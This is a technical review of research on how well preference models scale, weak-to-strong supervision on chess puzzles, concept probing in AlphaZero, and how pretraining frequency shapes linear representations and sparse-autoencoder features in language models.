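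The model's choices also followed length more closely than the voters' choices did, and this dependence tended to weaken with more data and larger models. Length is easy to detect and usually predicts the vote, so the model learns it first. Only the less common pairs where length fails teach the model to use a better cue. The relevant frequency is how often length agrees with the votes in the preference data, not pretraining frequency.

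As a model relies less on length, it should score lower on any test whose raters reward length more than StackExchange voters do. The lower score could hide an improvement in judging content.

### How style control works

Wang and colleagues tested this possibility with style control, a method adapted from Chatbot Arena's rankings.

1. For both answers in a pair, they measured the length in tokens and counted the lists, headers and pieces of bold text.
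2. For each of these features, they divided the difference between the answers by the sum. Answers of 600 and 200 tokens give 400/800, or 0.5. They then normalized the results.
3. They combined the four style differences, Z, with the difference D between the preference model's two scores: R = αD + β·Z.
4. They chose the weight α and the four weights in β to fit the test set's own labels as well as possible, using the same loss as in training.
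5. They compared the resulting loss with what they got when β was zero and only α was fitted.

This adjustment improves each preference model's fit as much as style can on the test set, so the remaining differences should mostly reflect content. If raters like long answers, the adjustment adds that preference to a model that ignores length, and it improves a model that already rewards length by less. Fitting α also rescales the scores, so general overconfidence should not explain the remaining losses.

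Controlling for style hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, but it changed them considerably on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the effect grew with model size and training data. With style controlled, the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion model on the subjective test sets except the GPT-4 labels, where it stayed slightly behind. More training data still did not help. Wang and colleagues do not explain why, but they suspect further conflicts between what forum voters and the other raters reward. Style cannot be the whole explanation, because HelpSteer2's labels depend little on it and more data did not improve results there either.

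The method does not show that raters are wrong to like longer answers, which may be more complete. It also covers only length and formatting, so other differences, such as emotional tone, remain in the results.

In a separate experiment, each preference model chose the best of 256 answers from a chatbot, and an AI judge evaluated the choices. The Arena-Hard benchmark instructs its judge to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers. On that benchmark, the 72-billion-parameter model clearly beat the 7-billion one, with or without style control, and results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. AlpacaEval asks its judge only which output is best from a human perspective. Its verdicts correlated so strongly with answer length that the two models were hard to distinguish until the team controlled for length, and the 72-billion model peaked at 0.6 million pairs. The benefit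 of scale therefore depended partly on how the judge worked. The instructions may not be the only reason, since Arena-Hard's judge also writes its own answer before comparing the other two.

### What ten times the parameters buys

Earlier work gives a sense of how large an improvement to expect. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained preference models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. Crowdworkers had chatted with a model and chosen the more helpful of two replies at each step. The accuracy of the preference models roughly followed

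accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The formula does not specify the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere the paper equates (log 10)/400 with about 1/174, which is only true of the natural logarithm. Ten times the parameters therefore adds 0.007 × 2.303 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. Ten times the data adds 3.5 points. If the fit held that far, raising accuracy from 72% to 80% through size alone would take about 90,000 times the parameters.

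The fit covers only the helpfulness data. On a dataset of preferences between summaries, Bai and colleagues found an abrupt change between models with a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and could not fit a simple formula to the trend.

The step from 7 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen study is almost exactly tenfold, which allows a rough comparison. The team tested the forum-trained models directly and also finetuned preference models on three public datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons, starting from either the ordinary pretrained model or the forum-trained one. The table gives the percentage of Chatbot Arena votes that the finetuned models predicted correctly, and the gain from the larger model in percentage points.

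| Finetuning data | Starting model | 7B | 72B | Gain | Gain with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | Ordinary | 62.1 | 62.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | Forum-trained | 63.8 | 65.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | Ordinary | 60.9 | 62.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | Forum-trained | 61.6 | 64.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | Ordinary | 65.5 | 67.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
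| RLHFlow (800,000) | Forum-trained | 66.0 | 68.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The larger model scores higher in every row, by an average of 1.7 points without style control and 2.0 with it. That is close to the 1.6 points from the 2022 fit, although the raters, models and training data were all different. Agreement with people's preferences therefore improves with size, but so slowly that the trend is easy to miss on a plot or among other differences. On difficult exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the same change in size added 6.7 to 11.1 points with style control.

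The reversal on harmlessness remained after finetuning. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model scored below the 7-billion-parameter one in all six comparisons on that test, by up to 3.8 points.

How a preference model is trained can matter more than its size. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports that existing reward models of 7 and 8 billion parameters scored from 57.1% to 63.8% on Chatbot Arena votes, a much larger difference than a tenfold increase in parameters made in the Qwen study.

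### Later tests of subjective judgment

If disagreement among raters hides the benefit of size, the benefit should be easier to see when all the labels come from a single source. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested judges of creative writing in such a setting. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit votes between stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They then trained smaller judges on that model's labels, and used each judge's choices between pairs of stories from a 4-billion-parameter writing model to train the writing model.

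Larger judges generally trained better writers, based on the 32-billion-parameter model's ratings of the resulting stories. Among judges that answered without reasoning first, the writers' Elo ratings rose from 1,467 with a 4-billion judge to 1,513 with an 8-billion judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion judge. The difference between the lowest and highest ratings corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. But among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion judge's writer was rated slightly higher than the 14-billion judge's.

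Size can thus help when a subjective target is consistent. But the same model supplied the labels and the final ratings, so the experiment mostly measures how well judges pass on that model's preferences. Human readers might not have agreed that the writing improved, since 94% of the stories in one highly rated set had the same opening line.

A larger model also can't use information it doesn't have. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,830 questions by different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those criteria and one that avoided them, and reward models had to pick the first without seeing the criteria. Larger models were not consistently better. In one family, the 20-billion-parameter model scored between 63% and 67% across three topic areas, while the 7-billion-parameter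 model scored between 66% and 75%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99% when it saw the criteria. It had also written the answers, which may have helped, but the result suggests that the low scores came from missing information rather than careless labels.

In *RMGAP*, by contrast, each prompt describes what the user wants, for example a precise legal definition instead of an explanation for teenagers. When researchers simply asked models to rank four answers, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model beat a 7-billion-parameter one by 11.5 points. It led a small model that used a better scoring method by only three points. The large model also belongs to a newer generation, so size may not explain all of its lead.

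Expert ratings of creative writing give a less encouraging result. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts from which the researchers had removed factual errors and serious grammatical mistakes. Conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. On the Chinese texts, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored 52.0%. The English scores are less reliable, because the 27-billion-parameter model's scores match those of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model exactly in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

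Among judges that reason before answering, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 62.6% on the Chinese texts and the 7-billion version scored 50.3%. Another 7-billion judge in the same series, built on a different base model, scored 73.3%. Doubling the size raised the score, but changing the base model made at least as much difference.

### Model, raters or test set

The Qwen models' accuracy on held-out StackExchange votes rose with both model size and the amount of data, so larger models did learn more about what those voters preferred. The flat trend in the Qwen study therefore does not look like a general limit of the models. But many StackExchange questions have a correct answer, so this is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

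Rater error explains some of this result. As with OpenAI's data, random errors in the test votes would make a real improvement look smaller, but they can't turn it into a decline.

The best-supported explanation is that the models learned what StackExchange voters reward, while the tests measured what chatbot users, annotators and GPT-4 reward. These groups are known to differ on style, and controlling for it recovered much of the 72-billion-parameter model's missing advantage. The larger model was also ahead after finetuning on preferences between chatbot answers. It is still unclear why more forum data doesn't help even with style controlled. Training models of several sizes on millions of Chatbot Arena votes, and testing them on held-out votes from the same site, would show whether this is also due to a mismatch between training and test preferences.

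This kind of mismatch can't explain OpenAI's flat result, because OpenAI drew its training and test comparisons from the same mixture of data. The slow growth in accuracy is still relevant to that result. If even models trained on correct human labels gain only a point or two for every tenfold increase in parameters, the strong ceiling rises slowly, and a larger student has little additional accuracy to recover.

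## Chess, where stronger students recover less

Burns and colleagues found that on chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap (PGR) than smaller ones did with the same supervisor. This suggests that unclear targets and slow improvement are not the main obstacles here. A computer can check the solution to a chess puzzle, whereas people can disagree about which chatbot answer is better. Larger models also become much better at chess when they learn from correct moves, so there is plenty of ability for weak labels to bring out.

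### Predicting the best move

The puzzles come from Lichess, a chess website. The model receives the moves of a game as text, up to a critical position, and has to write the next move. Some solutions have several moves, but the team tested only the first.

The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions and then predicted a move for each of another 50,000. The student trained on those predictions, including the wrong ones. Each label was only the supervisor's most likely move, so unlike in the other tasks, the labels did not include the supervisor's confidence.

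With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and accuracy barely changed with student size. Better supervisors led to higher PGR, above 40% when the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor. For any one supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, and the accuracy curves became less steep. Such curves may eventually turn downwards, and Burns and colleagues describe them as "potentially exhibiting inverse scaling", but they did not establish that larger students play worse.

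The paper's appendix contains a more worrying comparison. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included chess games, so the team could also prompt a model that had no puzzle training with the moves so far and let it continue the game. Larger models solved more puzzles this way. Yet some large students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model did when only prompted, so training on very weak labels sometimes undid part of what the prompt already brought out.

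### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

Because supervision worked better between models of similar size, the team tried crossing a wide gap in several small steps:

1. They finetuned a small model on correct solutions and had it label 50,000 new puzzles.
2. They finetuned a larger model on those labels and had it label another 50,000.
3. They finetuned a third, still larger model on the second model's labels and had it label a further 50,000.
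4. They finetuned the largest model on the third model's labels and tested it.

Suppose four models would reach 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct labels. If the smallest supervises the largest directly and PGR is 10%, the largest reaches 26%. If each model instead supervises the next one up, and each step recovers 40% of the gap between the supervisor's score and the student's ceiling, the second model reaches 28%, the third about 41% and the largest about 56%.

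In the experiment, bootstrapping raised PGR most for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of leveling off. The poor results for large students were therefore due at least partly to the gap between them and their supervisor, not to their size alone.

Bootstrapping did little for the language tasks and nothing for preferences, presumably because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened. Several steps should still do slightly better than one, since each supervisor is better than the one before. With preference ceilings of 60%, 64%, 68% and 72% and a constant PGR of 10%, three steps would bring the largest model to 62.2%, and one step would bring it to 61.2%. Preliminary experiments could easily miss a one-point difference.

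### A similar test with open models

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained two families of open models on Lichess puzzles. The Qwen3 supervisor had 0.6 billion parameters and solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, while the OLMo2 supervisor had 1 billion and solved 28.5%. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that students solved after training on weak labels or on the same number of correct labels, and the PGR calculated from these accuracies.

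| Student | Weak labels | Correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10.6 | 14.9 | 46% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 36.3 | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7 | 37.0 | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1 | 39.9 | 95% |
| OLMo2 1B | 34.7 | 37.7 | 67% |
| OLMo2 7B | 37.0 | 52.9 | 35% |
| OLMo2 13B | 38.3 | 54.5 | 38% |

Accuracy rose with student size in both families, so this is not inverse scaling. PGR did not fall steadily with size among the Qwen3 students. Among the OLMo2 students, it dropped by about half between 1 and 7 billion parameters, as the ceiling rose by 15 points and student accuracy rose by only 2.

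The Qwen3 result is strange because a supervisor that was wrong on 93% of puzzles produced a 14-billion-parameter student almost as good as one trained on correct solutions. Every model scored 0% in this test before training, so training may mainly have taught them to answer in the required form, which they can learn from bad moves too. If so, the high PGR is weak evidence that the labels identified the concept of a good move.

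Bootstrapping with ordinary weak labels raised the largest Qwen3 student only from 38.1% to 39.1%, because direct supervision had already brought it close to its ceiling.

### Why larger students recovered less

A fast-rising ceiling can lower PGR even while students improve, and chess ability does rise quickly with model size. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that larger chess models solved more puzzles unless they were too large for their training data, and that its largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached grandmaster strength in fast games against people. The OLMo2 results fit this explanation well. But a rising ceiling cannot explain why some of OpenAI's students did worse than the same models without training, so the labels must have made those students worse.

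On all three of OpenAI's tasks, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means they copied some errors. Larger chess students agreed less often than smaller ones, so increased copying does not explain the trend with size, but copying could still explain why the labels did harm.

Whether a student copies mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. In a side experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues compared two sets of labels with the same number of errors. The student barely improved on its labels when the errors came from a simpler classifier that it could reproduce exactly, but did much better when the errors were random. A small chess model's errors are unlikely to be random, since it may, for example, regularly capture a piece it should leave alone.

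The training procedure also gave chess students more opportunity to learn such errors. They trained on the labels five times without early stopping. Students on the language tasks trained on their labels twice, and the team kept the version that best matched held-out weak labels. Choosing the version this way added about 5 points of PGR. Repeating the chess experiment with a single pass would show how much of the poor result comes from the procedure.

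Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried to filter out the supervisor's mistakes. They used puzzles with known solutions to train a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether its move was correct, then kept only the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. About 95% of the labels kept from the Qwen3 supervisor were correct. With these labels, the largest Qwen3 student rose to 44.1%, above the 39.9% it reached with correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles. Correcting the few remaining errors did not improve the result, so the choice of puzzles mattered too. Adding bootstrapping raised the student to 48.2%. The same filtering raised the largest OLMo2 student only from 38.3% to 41.5%, still 13 points below its ceiling.

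A supervisor that makes no mistakes may still label only the puzzles it can solve. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles, judging difficulty by Lichess ratings, which are based on how often people solve each puzzle. The models improved on the test set as a whole and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as without this training, or slightly worse, so correct labels for easy puzzles were not enough to bring out whatever the models knew about the hardest ones.

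The open-ended answer format is a less convincing explanation. A chess position usually allows dozens of moves, so unsystematic mistakes would be spread over many answers and should be easier for a student to ignore than mistakes on a yes-or-no question. But the format did make the confidence loss, the most successful method on the language tasks, impractical for chess, because that method needs a small set of possible answers to balance against each other.

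A puzzle can also have winning moves other than its official solution. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to check moves that their filter classified as reliable but the dataset counted as wrong, and about two thirds led to a win by checkmate. Some weak labels that are counted as errors are therefore useful examples.

### How much chess the models had read

The chess games in OpenAI's pretraining data came only from players with an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, of at least 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player. The games record the moves people played, not the best move in each position, so the models had seen related text but not the puzzle task itself. Limited chess data might explain why PGR was low in general, but it does not easily explain why PGR fell with model size, because the larger models had evidently learned more from the same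 data.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of pretraining more directly. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from Lichess and finetuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only when they played the whole solution correctly.

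Models that predicted human games better in pretraining solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and final accuracy was as strong as −0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The amount of pretraining text affected this rate of improvement more than model size did.

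This makes limited pretraining a plausible reason for weak results in general, but the rewards in this study were always correct. Shen and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could train them on a weak player's moves and test whether more pretraining also helps students overcome wrong labels.

### Reading human concepts from AlphaZero

The training data for OpenAI's models included human chess, whereas DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and a search to explore what might follow. If a network needs human data to form human concepts, those concepts should be hard to find in AlphaZero.

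In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to look for chess concepts in the network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many concepts in each position, such as king safety or whether a player still has both bishops. The concept definitions came from Stockfish and 116 functions that the team wrote. They trained separate probes on each of the network's 20 main layers and on versions saved at different points during a million training steps. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000.

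For concepts with a numerical value, they measured accuracy with

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

so a perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. As controls, the team also trained probes on the board itself and on random target values.

Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was hard to read in AlphaZero until about 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer on, and it leveled off at around 128,000. Many other human concepts followed a similar course, generally becoming easier to read as AlphaZero got stronger and then leveling off.

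Threats and some measures of the balance of pieces were exceptions. In well-trained networks, probes could read them best from an early layer, and much less well from later ones. For one of the balance measures, the drop in later layers appeared after about 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information for further calculations and then either discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A researcher who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the stronger network no longer represented these concepts at all. Simple piece counts stayed easy to read throughout, so the network still represented the pieces themselves.

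The probes could use only a small part of the activations, so they may have missed concepts that the network spreads more widely. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were never easy to read from the activations. The positions came from human games, where human concepts are most likely to apply. The network's size was fixed, so the trend is about longer training, not more parameters.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

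Concepts that people already have are the easy case, because researchers can label examples of them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not have:

1. They chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever decided the choice had probably emerged late in training.
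2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction **v** with **v** · **z⁺** ≥ **v** · **z⁻** at every step, where **z⁺** and **z⁻** are the activations along the better and worse lines. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that qualified, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights.
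3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, using the final version's move choices as the target. They kept the concept only if this helped on new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They compared activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with activations from as many positions in human games. They kept concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's positions, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

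Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. Many of the rest were presumably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so this figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is hard to teach.

The team first tested the method on known concepts. For simple ones, such as which pieces are on the board, about ten labeled examples were often enough to find a direction nearly as accurate as one found with the full dataset. For strategic themes, the directions ranked 92% of new comparisons correctly. Pushing the network's activations along the better directions also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on the same theme. So although AlphaZero had learned without human games, these human concepts were not hard to find in its activations.

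Four grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted four new puzzles per concept. Their scores, measured by agreement with AlphaZero's move, rose from 0% to 42% for one player, and from 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44% for the others.

All four players improved, but each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the smallest improvement was one puzzle. No comparison group studied other positions, so part of the gain could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second test. Success also varied by concept. On one concept, a player matched none of AlphaZero's four moves before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On a concept that favors space over winning back material, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected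 its move in another puzzle afterwards.

### Knowledge that never appeared in human text

Burns and colleagues note that their models' pretraining data included human examples of many of the tasks, a problem they call pretraining leakage. They worry that a superhuman model may learn its most important abilities through reinforcement learning or self-supervision, without human examples of them, and that these abilities might be harder to elicit.

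AlphaZero is evidence against the broadest version of this worry, since probes can find many human concepts in a network that never saw a human game. The concepts AlphaZero developed on its own are a harder case. Schut and colleagues taught some of them to people, but they used AlphaZero's search to identify the better line of play and show the answer. A weak supervisor would have to choose the moves itself. The grandmasters' labels would have been unreliable, since at first each grandmaster matched AlphaZero on only 0 to 38% of moves. The study did not test whether AlphaZero could have learned from such labels without its own play getting worse.

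On the harder puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after training on human data sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but also made some wrong moves more likely. For all but the smallest model, single attempts improved, but how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct barely changed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the model choosing more reliably among moves it could already produce after learning from human games.

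OpenAI's image experiment comes closer to testing the worry, since its students had learned from unlabeled images and still beat their supervisor. But they had learned about ordinary objects that people recognize easily. A better test would take two equally strong chess models, one trained on human games and the other through self-play, and train both on the same weak player's moves. If the self-play model recovered much less, that would support the worry.

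## How often a fact must appear before a model represents it linearly

Chess models pretrained on more games gained more from later training, but nobody counted how often a particular chess concept came up in those games. Facts are easier to count, because a search can find every stretch of training text that mentions both France and Paris. A researcher can then check how simply the model represents the link between them. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for thousands of facts in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, the most direct test so far of whether a model's representations follow pretraining frequency.

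### One map for a whole relation

To complete "The capital city of France is", a model turns "France" into a list of activations in one of its middle layers, **s** (for subject). Later layers transform these in many nonlinear steps and end with another list, **o**, from which the model predicts "Paris". A linear relational embedding replaces all of those steps with one formula:

**o** ≈ βW**s** + **b**

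Here W is a matrix, **b** is a fixed list of numbers and β is a single number. This kind of formula, a multiplication followed by adding a constant, is an affine map. If the same W, **b** and β work for every country, then "capital of" is one simple operation on the model's representation of a country. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied this idea to language models and found that the map matched the model well for some relations and badly for others, such as the relation between a company and its CEO.

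Merullo and colleagues fitted a map for each relation. For capitals, the procedure works like this:

1. Choose eight countries and put each one in a prompt after some solved examples.
2. For each country, compute the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much every number in **o** changes when a number in **s** changes slightly.
3. Average the eight Jacobians to get W, and average what remains, **o** minus the Jacobian times **s**, to get **b**.
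4. Scale W by β, because the averaged Jacobian understates how strongly the answer depends on the subject.

The map is scored in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map and the model predict the same next word. Causality is how often edits computed from the map change the model's answer as intended. For example, a researcher runs the map in reverse to find what change to the activations for "France" should produce "Rome", makes that change while the model runs, and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

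The team relied mainly on causality rather than faithfulness, because a model early in training may give the same answer to almost everything, and a map that always produces that answer would look faithful. Causality is also more relevant to steering.

### Counting the facts

The study covered 25 factual relations, including capital cities, people's mothers and the instruments musicians play, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. The team excluded the relation between a landmark and its continent from the analysis because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

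Two of the models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, are open, and anyone can reconstruct their training data in its original order. The team tested eight checkpoints of these models, saved after 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens (words and word pieces). For each checkpoint, they counted how often the subject and object of each fact had appeared together in a training sequence up to that point. For the third model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), they could only count whole documents that contained both. On OLMo's data, document counts were only about 6% higher than sequence counts, so this difference should matter little.

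A passage can contain both names without stating the fact. For example, "France" and "Paris" also appear together in reports of tennis matches. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) examined documents in which a fact's two names appear together and found that most were broadly relevant, but only a fraction contained enough information to answer the factual question.

### Thresholds for a linear map

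The more often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, the higher its causality score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 when counting only the subjects and 0.59 when counting only the objects.

Merullo and colleagues called a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality was above 0.9. Relations consistently reached that level once their facts had appeared, on average, about 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, 1,000 times for OLMo-7B and 2,000 times for GPT-J. The stage of training made little difference. Even at the first checkpoint, with most of the training still to come, a relation whose facts had appeared that often very likely had a good linear map.

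These thresholds are averages over a relation, so we can't infer from them how often a single fact must appear. An average of 1,000 could come from a few facts that appear tens of thousands of times and many that hardly appear. Linearity becomes dependable at the threshold but can occur below it, since some relations with lower averages also had good maps.

The study also trained a regression on OLMo-7B that uses the quality of the linear map and the model's confidence in its answer to estimate how often an object, such as "The Beatles", occurs in the training text. When applied to GPT-J, the regression's estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% when using only confidence and accuracy, and 31% when always guessing the average.

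The regression made some very large errors. For Boötes, the constellation that contains the star Arcturus, it estimated 974,550 occurrences, but the true count was 2,817. It also did little better than guessing the average at estimating how often a subject and object appear together, even though that count correlated most strongly with linearity across relations. The link between frequency and linearity is evidently stronger for whole relations than for individual facts.

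### The star constellations

OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing five solved examples, but this relation's causality score is only 44%. A star and its constellation appear together about 21 times on average in the full dataset, far below the threshold. Of the 24 relations analyzed, only this one and the one between products and the companies that make them had accuracy far above causality, and both are rare in the training text.

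A model can therefore recall facts that it does not represent linearly. Someone who tested OLMo-7B only by editing its activations could wrongly conclude that it had learned little about constellations. During training, causality sometimes exceeded accuracy. For foods and their countries of origin, causality was 65% at a point when accuracy was 42%. By the end of training, the two scores differed by 11 points on average.

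Stars may be difficult because of their names as well as their rarity, according to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. The star "rho01 Cnc" is in the constellation Cancer, but in OLMo 3 7B the name mostly brought up "machining" and "CNC", the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. When the model wrote freely about stars, it mentioned the right constellation for 48% of them, but a readout of its activations at the star's name ranked the constellation among the top five words for only 6%. If the activations at the name partly represent something else, a map that starts from them will often fail, even if the model can work out the star from the rest of the prompt.

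The method used to fit the map could also cause a low linearity score. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call the Jacobian approximation crude and train a probe instead. They found that linearity differs between models and layers, and that rephrasing the question can change it. A low score from one method in one layer is therefore weak evidence that no linear map exists.

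### Does a larger model need fewer examples?

OLMo-7B needed only a quarter as much exposure as OLMo-1B. For a relation whose facts appear 2,000 times on average, the larger model would usually have a linear map good enough for control, and the smaller one often would not. Frequency and size may partly substitute for each other. If so, increasing size should help most with moderately common relations. Very common ones would already be linear in small models, and the rarest might still not be linear in large ones, so increasing size would seem to make no difference.

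Three models are too few to establish a law relating the threshold to model size, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. A power law fitted to the two OLMo results predicts a threshold of about 1,100 for a model of GPT-J's size, but the measured threshold was 2,000. GPT-J was also trained on different data, so factors other than size could have affected its threshold.

The behavioral study *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea of a trade-off. The researchers asked four OLMo-2 models which of two countries has the larger area. At each checkpoint, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict the answer from how often the language model had read each country's name, which country the question mentioned first, and the true areas. The 32-billion-parameter model began to answer by area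 after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never did so in the main stage of pretraining and kept choosing mostly by the order of the countries in the question.

So larger models learned the comparison from less text. But the study measured only their answers, so it does not show whether they also represented areas more linearly.

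### A weaker link in a newer model

The correlation of 0.82 may not carry over to other models and measures. On 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* reports a correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. Faithfulness correlated slightly more strongly with the frequency of the object alone (0.57) and only weakly with the frequency of the subject (0.14).

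A measure of salience predicted faithfulness better still. The researchers put each subject into the neutral phrase "... is known for" and used Jacobians to estimate which words its activations were making more likely. They then checked how highly this readout ranked the model's answer for a particular relation. Although the readout used no information about the relation, the ranking's correlation with faithfulness ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 across the seven models tested. They conclude that a relation is linear to the extent that the subject alone already makes the answer more likely. Frequency could be one cause of this, but not the only one.

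The two studies are hard to compare directly. The newer one used faithfulness, whereas Merullo and colleagues preferred causality. It also counted documents instead of training sequences and matched literal names without allowing for aliases. Faithfulness is a flawed measure because a map can match the model by elimination when a relation has only a few possible answers. Asked where 91 people had studied, the model predicted "University" as the first word for 54 of them, and a map that also produced "University" counted as correct.

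The newer study provides some evidence about individual facts. It tested 22 countries, using only those whose capitals the model named correctly. The map gave the right capital for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 that the researchers had added, which are rarer in text. It gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco. The samples are small, but the map seems to work less well for rarer subjects even within a single relation.

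### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Unlike relations, most concepts don't come with lists of subjects and objects, so researchers have to search the activations for the directions the model uses. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of millions. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many directions at once. Each direction, or feature, ideally corresponds to one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

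Claude could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. To see what determined whether a concept had a feature, they looked at 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they took the five features that responded most strongly to its name and had Claude describe what else activated them. A person then judged whether any description was specific to that concept.

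Elements that the training text mentions often almost always had a feature, and those it rarely mentions did not. The same pattern held in the other categories, with similar thresholds. The chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of features that ever become active)

Many features in the larger dictionaries never became active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million active features, so a concept had an even chance of getting a feature if it appeared a little less than once in every 12 million tokens. In the smallest, with about a million active features, that frequency was close to once in a million tokens. By this rule, finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion active features.

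Templeton and colleagues varied the size of the autoencoders' dictionary but not the size of Claude, so this rule describes how large a dictionary must be to find a concept. It is also unclear whether the concept's frequency in Claude's training data or in the autoencoders' training data matters, because the two datasets were similar and a concept rare in one was rare in the other. A concept without its own feature may still be represented, since a model could specify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Claude could list all of the London boroughs, for example, but the autoencoders did not isolate a direction for each one.

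### Frequency along the number line

Numbers allow a more gradual comparison because large ones are usually rarer than small ones. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four collections of pretraining text and described each one with

count(N) ∝ N^α

The number 10 appears 100 times as often as 1,000 if α is −1, and 10,000 times as often if α is −2. The team projected nine models' activations for different numbers onto a line and measured how compressed the line was. Models whose training text contained relatively more large numbers had less compressed lines, and models with less compressed lines were better at judging which of two numbers is larger. But with only four collections of text, other differences between the models could easily explain the pattern.

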